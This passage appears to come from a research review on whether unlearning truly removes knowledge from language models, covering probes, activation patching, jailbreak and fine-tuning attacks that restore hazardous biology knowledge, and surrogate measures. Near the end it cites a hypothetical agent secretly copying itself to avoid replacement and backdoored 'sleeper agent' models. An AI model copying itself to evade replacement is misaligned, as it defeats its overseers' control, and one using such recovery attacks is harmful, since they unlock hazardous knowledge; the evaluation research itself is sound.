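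After refusal training, probes can still recover a lot of the information that a model refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested three chat models with two to nine billion weights. They used jailbreaks to get numerical answers to questions the models tended to refuse, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They gave each model a harmless sentence naming the occupation and trained a probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations. In the largest model, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked on the chat versions, which suggests that refusal training had left those representations in place.

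This doesn't prove that the models had stored the figures, because a probe might predict them from other information in the activations about an occupation, such as its pay or working hours. Shrivastava and Holtzman also had the models compare pairs of occupations, and for some attributes the resulting rankings closely matched the probe's predictions. That is some evidence that the models use the information, although the comparisons could rest on the same associations.

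Jang and colleagues trained probes on the layers of a Zephyr model treated with RMU and recovered no meaningful information. Yet five harmless examples were enough to restore the knowledge in a model treated with RMU, so the probe result looks like a false negative. Deeb and Roger explain that probes can detect information in the activations but aren't powerful enough to detect it in the weights.

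The ELM version of Zephyr shows the difference within a single model. When Jang and colleagues put meaningless Hindi text before the questions, without changing the weights, the probes' accuracy rose along with the model's own.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends its calculation by multiplying the activations of its last layer by a fixed matrix U, which gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The lens applies the same step to an earlier layer l:

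scores = U·h_l.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer, which shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. If the right answer scores well at a middle layer and its score then falls, the later layers are probably suppressing it.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to Zephyr. Answers read from the best layer of the original model were correct 66.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 31.8% and 38.6% after two unlearning methods and to 48.2% after safety training. With RMU, it was close to guessing at every layer. But they still recovered the knowledge from most of the protected models. One way was to remove the directions in the activations responsible for the unlearning, much as removing the refusal direction undoes refusal training.

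The lens can miss knowledge because U is matched to the way the original model arranges its activations. If unlearning rotates or shifts those activations, U may fail to decode an answer they still contain.

Accuracy far below chance can also suggest that knowledge remains, as it does in a model trained always to give the wrong year. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the lens to compare the right answer with a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. After unlearning by gradient difference, accuracy in some later layers was only about 20%.

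### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run two models on the same text, copy the activations of one into the other at a chosen layer, and let the second model finish the calculation. Its remaining layers may decode activations that a fixed matrix can't.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built an Unlearning Depth Score on this idea. It compares a treated model with the original and with one that never trained on the forget set. They give the original model a question and answer from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and note the log-probability of the key words in the answer. They then replace its activations at one layer, at the points where it predicts those words, first with the never-trained model's and then with the treated model's. If Δ_never and Δ_treated are the resulting falls in log-probability,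 then for that layer

erasure = Δ_treated/Δ_never, limited to between 0 and 1.

A value of 1 means that the original model can recover the answer no better from the treated model's activations than from those of a model that never learned the fact. A value of 0 means that it can still recover the answer from the treated model's activations. The depth score averages this ratio over the layers where Δ_never exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers where Δ_never is larger.

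In one example, the answer was that an author wrote historical fiction, and the treatment had taught the model to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the never-trained model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the treated model's by 0.299, so the erasure was 0.23. The depth score for the whole example was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still readable. The corresponding score based on the logit lens was 0.801, close to complete erasure.

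To check the depth score, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. If we pick one model at random from each group, the score puts them in the right order 97.1% of the time. A score of 0.77 was the best dividing line between the groups.

They then scored 150 treated versions of Llama 3.2, a model with one billion weights, covering eight unlearning methods. When they chose each method's settings by other measures, six of the eight scored below 0.77, which by this test means they suppressed at least part of the knowledge instead of deleting it. Training on "I don't know" answers scored lowest, at 0.251, and RMU scored 0.667.

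That share depends on the settings. When Lee, Kim and Jo included the depth score in choosing them, NPO's score rose from 0.619 to about 0.82, which is above the line. The line comes from models that had either learned the facts normally or never seen them. Treated models fall between these groups, so the line may be less reliable for them, just as a medical test that separates very ill patients from healthy ones often does worse on borderline cases.

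The test could also produce false positives. The original model can still produce the answer, so activations that only identify the author might be enough for its later layers to supply the rest. False negatives are possible because the score stops at 1, so it can't distinguish missing knowledge from activations too scrambled for the original model to use. UNDIAL, the method with the highest score (0.871), scored only 0.091 out of 1 on a separate test of whether its models resembled the never-trained one. This suggests that its high score came partly from disrupting the activations rather than removing knowledge.

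Developers rarely have a never-trained model, but they can still measure Δ_treated alone. In the 150 models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full score. Developers can use it to compare how deep treatments went, but not to tell whether any went deep enough.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore a lost ability from inside the model. They studied image classifiers, so their figures may not carry over to language models. They took a model pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on two sets of ten classes, and used 12 methods to make it forget birds in one set and petrol pumps in the other.

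Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Because so few are active, many features correspond to something recognisable. The researchers chose the features most specific to the forgotten class. Switching these off cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points but changed accuracy on the others by less than one. In the treated model, they then set each of these features to

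new value = treated + 10 × (original − treated)

and let the remaining layers finish. If the model recognised birds again, they concluded that the treatment had only suppressed the class.

Eight of the 12 methods failed this test on both sets of images, with accuracy on the forgotten class rising above 80% after restoration at at least one of the three layers tested. Most of these models had scored at or near zero before restoration.

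But the missing values come from the original model, and the formula exaggerates them. If a feature is 1 in the original and 0 in the treated model, the formula sets it to 10. So the test may show only that the later layers still respond to bird features, not that the treated model can still compute them.

One of the eight methods restarted from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without the forgotten class. The resulting model still had a high score, which *Suppression or Deletion* attributes to features learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but the score could also be a false positive. Only a model trained without any images of birds, even in pretraining, could settle the question.

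A failed restoration is also ambiguous. Restoration stayed at 0% throughout for one method, which resets some of the model's layers, and the researchers count this as deletion. But the features might still be present, even if the layers that used them no longer can. Sparse autoencoders can also find features in models with random weights, so finding a feature doesn't prove that the model learned anything.

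### Neurons that hold an answer down

Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism of suppression itself. They scored the influence of each neuron, meaning each single number in the activations, on the right answer y to a question x:

A = h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h.

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the other factor is the slope, which is how quickly the answer's probability changes as h changes. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.03, the influence is +0.06, so the neuron makes the answer more likely. A negative influence means the neuron makes the answer less likely.

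Unlearning that erases a fact should shrink the positive influences, while unlearning that only hides it could leave them much as they were and add negative influences that cancel them out. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that produce these negative influences "spurious unlearning neurons". They studied unlearning of facts about celebrities in versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with three billion weights. Across the methods they analysed, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank, so by this measure none of the methods mainly erased what it targeted. The measure is only an estimate, because a slope describes small changes and one neuron's effect can depend on the others.

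They then added a penalty for new negative influence to gradient difference. They retrained the treated Llama models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, using only questions the models had got wrong after unlearning. Accuracy rose to 68% after gradient ascent and 48% after gradient difference, but only 15% with the penalty. The questions had three options, so 15% is no better than guessing.

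The penalty makes later influence scores less informative because the developer has trained the model to do well on them. The retraining result is stronger evidence, and it is less one-sided than the influence scores, since NPO reached only 18% without the penalty.

### How far the activations have moved

Xu, Yue and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved a model's activations overall in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first released in 2025). They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining almost restores the original accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if the model also loses what it was meant to keep. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

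Their summary measure starts from the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most at each layer. It locates the original and treated models' average activations on that plane, as points p_l and p′_l, and averages the distance between them over all L layers:

drift = (1/L) Σ ‖p′_l − p_l‖.

The experiments used several models, mainly Yi-6B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Yi-6B after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates. The original model had 78.9% accuracy on the forget set.

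| Training steps | Drift after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Medium | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Large | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% |

Accuracy collapsed in all three models, but the drift, measured before any relearning, identified the one that would not recover. Low accuracy alone gave much less warning. However, the large steps had also reduced accuracy on the retain set to zero, and relearning hardly improved it, so the high drift reflected broad damage to the model rather than the loss of only the chosen material. The relearning also used the forget set, so it may have taught some of the material again, which could explain why two of the models finished above their original accuracy.

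Using a method that changes only the most influential weights, Xu and colleagues found some cases of forgetting that looked irreversible but were not catastrophic. In one of them, drift on the forget set was 11.8, and relearning raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. The model in the middle row of the table had drifted almost exactly as far but recovered completely. It had unlearned by a different method, but it also relearned from the forget set, whereas the model that recovered only slightly relearned from part of the retain set. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Forgetting may therefore look irreversible only because the attempt to reverse it was weak.

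Drift can also be large when the knowledge is intact, because a model can rearrange its activations without losing what they represent. Lee, Kim and Jo tested centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between two models' activations that Xu and colleagues also use. It correctly ordered only 64.8% of pairs in which one model had trained on the forget set and the other hadn't, compared with 50% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to certify that unlearning will last.

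### From a trace to an ability

A positive result from any of these tests shows that the right tool can find a trace of the material in a particular model, on particular inputs. The model can recover the ability only if it can also turn that trace into a useful answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorised facts from text whose wording never varied. The models stored the facts in their weights, but linear probes couldn't read them from the activations for the names they were about, and the models could barely use them to answer questions, even after fine-tuning on other questions.

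Tests that measure HIV DNA have a similar limitation. Most of the viral DNA that doctors find in patients on long-term treatment is damaged and can't restart an infection, so the amount is a poor predictor of whether the virus will return.

The effort needed to recover a behaviour also matters, and a single measurement doesn't show it. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that their depth score could replace some of the slower tests, because it stays stable when they round a model's weights or retrain the model once on the forget set. But they also report that one round of retraining can quickly restore a model's written answers while barely changing the knowledge that the score measures, so the score's stability doesn't show that it predicts recovery. To test that, researchers would have to compare the score with the effort of recovery across many treated models.

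## Whether cheap measures predict recovery across many models

In a comparison across many models, each treated model corresponds to one clinical trial. ΔS is how much treatment lowers the model's score on a measure that is easy to run, such as a knowledge test, and ΔT is how much it lowers the amount of the behaviour an attacker can recover. If ΔS and ΔT are not correlated across models, a developer who picks the treatment with the best score on the easy measure is choosing more or less at random.

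### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The forget set was the hazardous biology material accompanying WMDP. They saved eight copies of the model at different points while applying each method and added one model published by another group, for a total of 65 models.

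They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the model itself. Two disturbed its internal activity, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it on biology papers or ordinary Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it couldn't contain the answer to a particular one.

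To compare the methods, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and side effects in one number:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability)/(fall that would reach guessing).

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess at the biology questions and has lost nothing else. Circuit breaking, for example, lowered accuracy on those questions by 44 percentage points, and a drop of 45 would have reduced the model to guessing. It also lowered general ability by one point, so its score is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. The table shows the best-scoring copy for each method.

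| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
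| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

No method withstood every attack, and fine-tuning was the most effective. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. As with the five harmless examples that restored an RMU model, this is too little training to have taught the answers. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, though their appendix also lists a few runs of 25 or 50 steps.

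TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR model could hardly write a fluent answer, so nobody would want to use it. Such damage doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering, because the model trained with gradient difference wrote just as badly and tampering still brought its accuracy back to 67%.

### The test score as a predictor

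Che and colleagues don't report how well accuracy after unlearning predicts accuracy after the best tampering attack, but we can calculate it from the table. Across the eight methods, the correlation is −0.16. All eight started from the same model, so this is also the correlation between ΔS and ΔT. Accuracy after unlearning accounts for about 2% of the variation in what attackers could recover (R² = 0.02). The relationship is slightly in the wrong direction, because methods with lower accuracy after unlearning tended to allow more recovery.

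With only eight points, the 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.78 to +0.62. The scores after unlearning all lie between 24% and 32%, so the correlation shows only whether small differences between apparently successful treatments predict recovery. The data also cover a single base model, and TAR accounts for about three quarters of the variation in recovery. Without TAR, the correlation is −0.30. These results don't prove that the test score is useless in general, but a developer who chose the method with the lowest score would have picked ELM, and attackers restored that model to 71%, the same score they got from the original model.

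Accuracy after the best prompt attack is a more demanding measure because it includes an attempt to extract the knowledge. Its correlation with accuracy after tampering is 0.26, but this drops to about zero when TAR is excluded.

Another way to test a surrogate is to hold it fixed and see whether the true endpoint still varies. Xiao and colleagues did this for MCU, their method for resisting relearning. They saved a copy of the model after every pass through the training data, with and without MCU, and ran the same relearning attack on each copy. Then they compared copies whose accuracy on the forget set was almost the same before the attack. After the attack, the copies treated with MCU had lower accuracy on both sets of questions, so accuracy before the attack fails Prentice's criterion here too.

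### Using one attack to predict another

A developer who can't try every attack might hope to use the results of a few to predict the results of the rest. Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised the accuracy of each of 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attack results that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, whereas they would have needed nearly eleven if the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses.

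Some of this agreement is probably automatic. A model that has barely begun unlearning has lost little capability, so every attack on it will restore only a little. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Results from the prompt attacks were especially similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between them, so surviving five of these attacks is closer to passing one test than five. Results from the tampering attacks were less correlated with one another and with those from the prompt attacks.

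Fine-tuning was more useful for estimating an upper bound on how much prompt attacks could raise accuracy. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then provided a prompt attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

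This matters even for closed models, whose users can't fine-tune them freely. The developer can fine-tune a copy and use the result as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might bring out. That estimate can still be too low, since the first attack that came from outside exceeded the ceiling for five models. It may also hold only for the task the developer tests. When the researchers switched to the institute's own biology test and controlled for each model's original WMDP score, WMDP scores after most tampering attacks only weakly predicted the new results. The exceptions were deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text.

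Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result from any prompt attack. They held out all the models treated by one method at a time and predicted their results from the other models. This is a good design because a developer with a new unlearning method would also have to predict from models treated by other methods. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when only prompt attacks were allowed and 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed too. However, the two strongest prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, so the prompt-attack predictors often included a close match for the result being predicted. A new attack might resemble none of the predictors, and its results could then be harder to predict.

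A ceiling can hold without ranking methods correctly. *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated attack that repeatedly revises its prompts and keeps the ones that recover the most knowledge. The paper compares NPO with a simpler variant, SimNPO. On WMDP, models treated with the two methods had similar forgetting scores and regained knowledge at a similar pace when fine-tuned, but the prompt attack succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU's invented authors, the forgetting scores were again broadly similar, but the attack succeeded 36% of the time against NPO and 60% against SimNPO. Two methods are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who ranked them by relearning speed would not have predicted either difference.

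Che and colleagues repeated their comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 that other groups had fine-tuned, eight to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning attacks again did at least as well as the best prompt attack on every model except the one trained to comply. With only nine models, they found no clear correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked.

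### How much the treatment changed

Measurements inside the model might do better than test scores, since they don't depend on what the model is willing or able to write. The simplest idea is to measure how much the treatment changed the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, do this through the model's sensitivity to each weight. For weight i, they calculate

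F_i = average over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the model's error on a text and the slope ∂L/∂θ_i is how quickly that error changes as the weight changes. They put these values into one long list for the original model and another for the treated model, and report the distance between the two lists as a percentage of the original's length. They do this separately for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general text.

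They then ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1, each treated with a different method. The shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on the two measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.) Models that changed more under treatment tended to regain more accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if a large change meant deep removal.

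This result probably reflects how they measured recovery, as the number of points gained during the attack. Three of the 11 treatments had done almost nothing, so those models had little to regain. Three others had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do much, and it regained almost nothing. The five in between regained 6 to 30 points. A correlation across these groups mainly shows that a model can only regain points it has lost.

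If treatment lowers one model's accuracy from 65% to 64% and retraining returns it to 65%, the model gains one point. If another model falls to 25% and rises to 45%, it gains 20. The smaller gain makes the first model look more robust, but an attacker would much rather have it because it ends up more accurate. Xiao and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring the accuracy after relearning to the size of the gain. Ataee and Triantafillou deal with the three wrecked models by checking the shift on general text, which was over 11% for those models and small for the others. They don't treat a large shift on the forget set as evidence of lasting removal.

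### How close an answer is to coming out

A more direct measure is whether the forgotten material still appears in the model's internal activity. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, reason that relearning mostly reconnects knowledge to the model's output, so knowledge that is already close to the output should come back faster. Their measure, J-Access, adapts the logit lens, which can fail if unlearning has rearranged the model's activity. Before applying the output matrix U to an earlier layer's activity h_l, they multiply that activity by another matrix, J_l:

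scores = U · norm(J_l h_l).

J_l estimates how a small change at layer l would affect a later layer, averaged over a lot of ordinary text. "Norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before producing an output. The result is a score for every token the model could write.

Song and colleagues used TOFU. Each of their questions points to a forgotten author without giving the name. They discard the questions on which the model writes the name anyway, since an ordinary test would catch those. On the rest, they check whether any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of a range of middle and later layers. The share of questions on which this happens is the access rate, A. They compare it with the rates for the original model and for one that never trained on the forgotten authors:

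J-Access = (A_treated − A_never)/(A_original − A_never).

If the rates are 45% for the treated model, 10% for the never-trained one and 60% for the original, J-Access is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7. A value of 0 means the treated model's rate matches the never-trained model's, and 1 means it matches the original's.

They applied this to 398 publicly available models, covering eight unlearning methods with many different settings. The access rate was higher than the never-trained model's in 85% of them, and clearly higher in 73% after correcting for the number of models tested. The median J-Access was 0.69, so the typical treatment had moved a model less than a third of the way to one never trained on the authors. The median was 0 for NPO and 1 for training on "I don't know" answers.

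J-Access is broadly consistent with the depth score from activation patching, with a rank correlation of −0.72. The correlation is negative because a deep treatment should leave little access. But the two measures can differ on particular methods. UNDIAL ranked deepest when Lee, Kim and Jo chose the settings for each method, but its median J-Access was 0.88, close to that of an untreated model. The settings may explain the difference, since the median covers both good and bad ones.

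### Which models recover, and which facts

Song and colleagues then checked whether the measure predicts recovery, which most studies of internal traces don't do. They selected models across a range of methods and forgetting scores, retrained each on some of the forgotten authors, and tested it on the others, as Deeb and Roger had done with separate facts. They also retrained the never-trained model in the same way and subtracted its recovery rate from each treated model's. Finally, they counted the steps each model needed before the average probability it gave to the right answers reached half the original model's.

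| Outcome | Rank correlation with J-Access |
|---|---|
| Extra recovery, all models tested | +0.35 |
| Extra recovery, allowing for forgetting score and general ability | +0.33 |
| Extra recovery, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, using words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Extra recovery, only models that passed the forgetting test | +0.18 |

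J-Access is therefore more informative than a test score, since its association with recovery hardly changes after accounting for the ordinary measures. The result for steps is the most encouraging, because the amount of training needed to relearn something is the best practical measure of removal for most kinds of knowledge. But a correlation of −0.70 means that J-Access accounts for about half the variation in the models' order, which would fall short of the German institute's standard for a proven surrogate.

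The correlation with extra recovery was weakest among models that had passed the ordinary forgetting test, at +0.18, or about 3% of the variation. Part of the drop may be due to the narrower range, since any correlation tends to shrink when the cases are more alike. But a developer would consider releasing only models that had passed this test, so it needs to tell good treatments from bad within this group.

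J-Access also failed to predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues scored each fact before the attack, then measured how often a fact that later returned had scored higher than one that didn't. Chance is 50%. The result was 50.4% for the version of J-Access they had specified in advance and 58.2% for a much simpler measure, the probability of the right answer before the attack. Adding J-Access to the simpler measures made practically no difference.

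Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share, and that retraining on a few authors reopens it for all of those facts. This explanation fits Deeb and Roger's results. J-Access would then measure how firmly the shared route is closed, not whether any single fact has been removed. That would be a problem for anyone who wants proof that one particular fact is gone, such as a person who has asked a company to remove their address.

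### Training a model to pass the test

If high J-Access goes with easy recovery, training models to score low on it might make recovery harder. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a J-Access penalty to the unlearning loss. They trained three models at each of three penalty strengths and compared these nine models with gradient difference and RMU models whose depth scores were unusually high or low.

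| Treatment | J-Access | Depth score | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

The penalty lowered the surrogate, J-Access, from 0.67 to 0.55, but recovery rose from 0.283 to 0.387. General ability also fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47. In medicine, this would be called the surrogate paradox. The training apparently kept the names out of the places that J-Access measures, without removing what retraining could use.

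The size of the increase in recovery is uncertain, because each setting had three models and J-Access fell by a fairly small amount. But the result would be a problem for the penalty even if recovery had stayed the same, because a developer watching only J-Access would have reported progress.

The depth score did better on the four comparison models, where high scores went with almost no recovery and low scores with a lot. It also separated the unpenalised models from the shallow gradient difference models, which had similar J-Access but recovered almost three times as much. But Song and colleagues picked the four comparison models for their extreme depth scores, and a measure usually looks best at the extremes. Among the penalised models, the depth score hardly changed while recovery rose by more than a third. Nobody had trained these models to score well on depth, and a penalty for shallow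 unlearning might make that measure unreliable too.

So J-Access has some validity, but only for models whose developers never used it in training. A developer who does use it is somewhat like a clinic that earns a bonus for good blood pressure readings and repeats the measurement until it gets one. Drug trials have no exact equivalent, because a drug can't adjust itself to the blood test.

### Patients and trials, facts and models

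In medicine, surrogates often correlate well with the outcome at the individual level but poorly at the trial level, as Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials*, for example, combined data on 2,846 patients from 14 trials of treatments for a group of cancers. Patients whose cancer hadn't progressed after a year tended to live longer, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But the association between a treatment's effect on progression and its effect on survival was low by the German institute's standard.

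Song and colleagues found that J-Access had some success at predicting which models would recover, but almost none at predicting which facts within a model would. If we treat the facts in a model as its patients, this is the reverse of the pattern in drug trials. The difference makes sense because patients vary in general health, which affects both their tumours and their survival, so the two are correlated whatever the drug does. The facts in a TOFU model are much more alike. The model learned them in the same way, a single treatment suppressed them all, and they probably return through the same route.

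An association between a marker and outcomes within trials doesn't guarantee one across trials, or vice versa. Schultzberg (2026) proves this in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which applies trial-level surrogacy to changes in AI products. For example, each extra point on a marker might add two months of good health in one drug trial and take away a month in another. The marker could account perfectly for how patients fare within each trial, but someone who knew only that a third drug raised it by four points couldn't tell whether to expect benefit or harm.

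*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that individual-level association is useful for managing patients, because it helps doctors tell who is likely to do well. A developer choosing between unlearning methods needs trial-level association instead.

### How many treatments a validation needs

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, studied companies that test each change to an AI product with an automatic evaluation and would like to skip the slower experiment on real users. The company uses past changes that went through both tests to estimate how large an improvement on the evaluation has to be before the risk of no real benefit falls below a chosen limit. In medicine, this threshold is called the surrogate threshold effect. In simulations with a true R² of 0.6 and a limit of 5%, the error rate averaged over many collections of past changes was safely below the limit. But a company has only one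 collection, and some collections gave a threshold that was too low. The real error rate exceeded the limit in 20% of collections with 100 changes, 13% with 200 and 6% with 400.

By that standard, validating an unlearning measure soundly would take a few hundred treatments. The number depends on how strong the relationship is and how much certainty the developer wants. The German institute's rule requires the low end of the confidence interval for the correlation, R, to be at least 0.85. A standard approximation suggests that meeting this rule would take about 15 treatments if the observed correlation is 0.95 and about 86 if it is 0.90, assuming that the treatments are independent and the measurements precise.

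The bigger difficulty is that the models are not independent. Che and colleagues had 65 models and Song and colleagues had 398, but each study covered only eight unlearning methods. Eight copies of a model from the same training run are more like repeated measurements of one model than eight separate trials. Models made with different settings of a method are more informative, and they can help a developer tune that method. But for predicting how a new method will behave, both studies have closer to eight data points than to 65 or 398.

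Validating a surrogate on a small collection of trials often gives the wrong result. Ge and colleagues simulated validations with 10, 20 or 30 drug trials, using criteria that one research team had presented to the FDA. About 5% of the validations wrongly accepted the surrogate as fully valid when its true R² was only 0.30, and about a quarter did when it was 0.65, which was also too low to justify acceptance. When the surrogate was excellent, with a true R² of 0.95 and a real association between individuals, at least about a quarter of the validations still failed to accept it.

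Ge and colleagues also examined 11 real trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, where the surrogate was whether a sensitive test still found cancer cells after treatment. R² was 0.68, with an uncertainty range of 0.28 to 0.89. The drugs had fairly similar effects, which made the relationship harder to see. The eight methods that Che and colleagues compared present the same difficulty because their test scores fall in a narrow range.

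Measurement error makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg gives the formula

observed R² = reliability of ΔS × reliability of ΔT × true R²,

where reliability is the share of the variation in the measured effects that reflects real differences. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how noisy each measurement is. AI researchers can also reduce the noise by using more questions and repeating each retraining run on fresh copies of the model, which is much cheaper than enrolling more patients.

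Adding more questions won't correct the error from a grader whose accuracy differs between the two models. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a treatment improves quality by 2 percentage points, but the automatic grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the treated system. The measured effect is a fall of a quarter of a point, and a larger test only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Tests of unlearning carry this risk because unlearning often changes how a model phrases or formats its answers.

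Mixing different kinds of treatment creates the opposite problem. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the surrogate has an R² of zero. One group does better on both the surrogate and the true endpoint, so pooling them raises R² to 0.81. A study that pooled light fine-tuning with heavy retraining, for example, could easily make this mistake. Heavy retraining might beat light fine-tuning on every measure, even if those measures didn't help in choosing between two kinds of heavy retraining.

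A large and precise validation may also show that the surrogate doesn't work. Schultzberg took 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing two headlines for the same article, and had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² between clarity and clicks was only 0.023. The resulting threshold was a 134-point improvement, but the largest possible improvement was 100 points, so under the rule every headline needed a real experiment.

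Even if a quick test predicted recovery well when it was validated, it needs checking after developers start to rely on it. Once a company skips the full test for every change that scores well on the quick one, it stops collecting evidence about the changes it approves, and the quick test could stop predicting the full result without anyone noticing. Schultzberg therefore recommends running the full experiment on a random sample of the changes that the quick test would have approved. For unlearning, the developer would take a random sample of the models that passed the quick test and run relearning attacks on them, including attacks that didn't exist when the test was validated.

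## Behaviours that disappear in tests and persist elsewhere

Relearning attacks suit knowledge, because testers can agree on what recovery looks like: the model gives the right date or it doesn't. But developers also use fine-tuning to stop models from cheating, deceiving people or writing abuse. These are dispositions, and much of the ability behind them has to stay, since a model that can't understand a lie can't warn anyone about one. The true endpoint is therefore the model's conduct across all the situations it will meet, including those that look nothing like a test:

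real rate of misconduct = Σ w(s) × p(s).

Here p(s) is how often the model misbehaves in situation s, w(s) is how common that situation is in real use, and the sum runs over every situation. A tester calculates the same kind of sum over situations they have chosen. When the aim is to remove knowledge, a tester can hold back some of the facts in the forget set and check them later. Nobody has a similar list of situations for conduct, and every new tool or customer adds more.

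In many tests, the model reads a short description of a situation and says what it would do, but nobody observes what it actually does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how agents behave. Agents are models connected to software that feeds them information and carries out their actions. In the paper's example, a model could avoid being replaced by secretly copying itself. A model answering a questionnaire reads about the replacement and says whether it would make the copy. An agent would have to notice the news in an email, among chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and could then do anything its tools allowed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the answers might still predict behaviour.

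Tests of conduct also agree poorly with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a wide range of such tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one test barely predicts its rank on another.

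### Planted behaviours that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained bad behaviour into models, then tested whether safety training removed it. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed marker. The researchers tried three standard methods: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against them.

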